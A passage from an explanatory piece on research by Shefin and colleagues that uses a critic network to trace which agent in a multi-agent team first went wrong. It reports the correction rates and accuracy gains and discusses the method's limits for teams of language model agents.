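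To correct such errors, Shefin and colleagues used a *critic*, a network that estimates, from the whole team's actions, how well an agent will do. With it, they calculated how strongly each agent's action affected each of the others and whether small deviations would grow or fade. They then followed the strongest growing influence back from the agent flagged first. This corrected between 40% and 71% of the cases in which a later agent had been flagged first, and raised overall accuracy to between 88.2% and 99.4%. The method assumes that only one agent went wrong to begin with, which the researchers had arranged here.

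These results support the reply, since analysing the networks and linking the results often traced the failure to its source. But the critic receives every agent's actions, so it can represent effects between agents that would not be apparent from any single agent's network. The researchers also analysed runs that had already failed, which is easier than predicting a failure. Teams of language model agents do not normally have a critic, so the nearest substitute would be to repair suspect messages and rerun the system.
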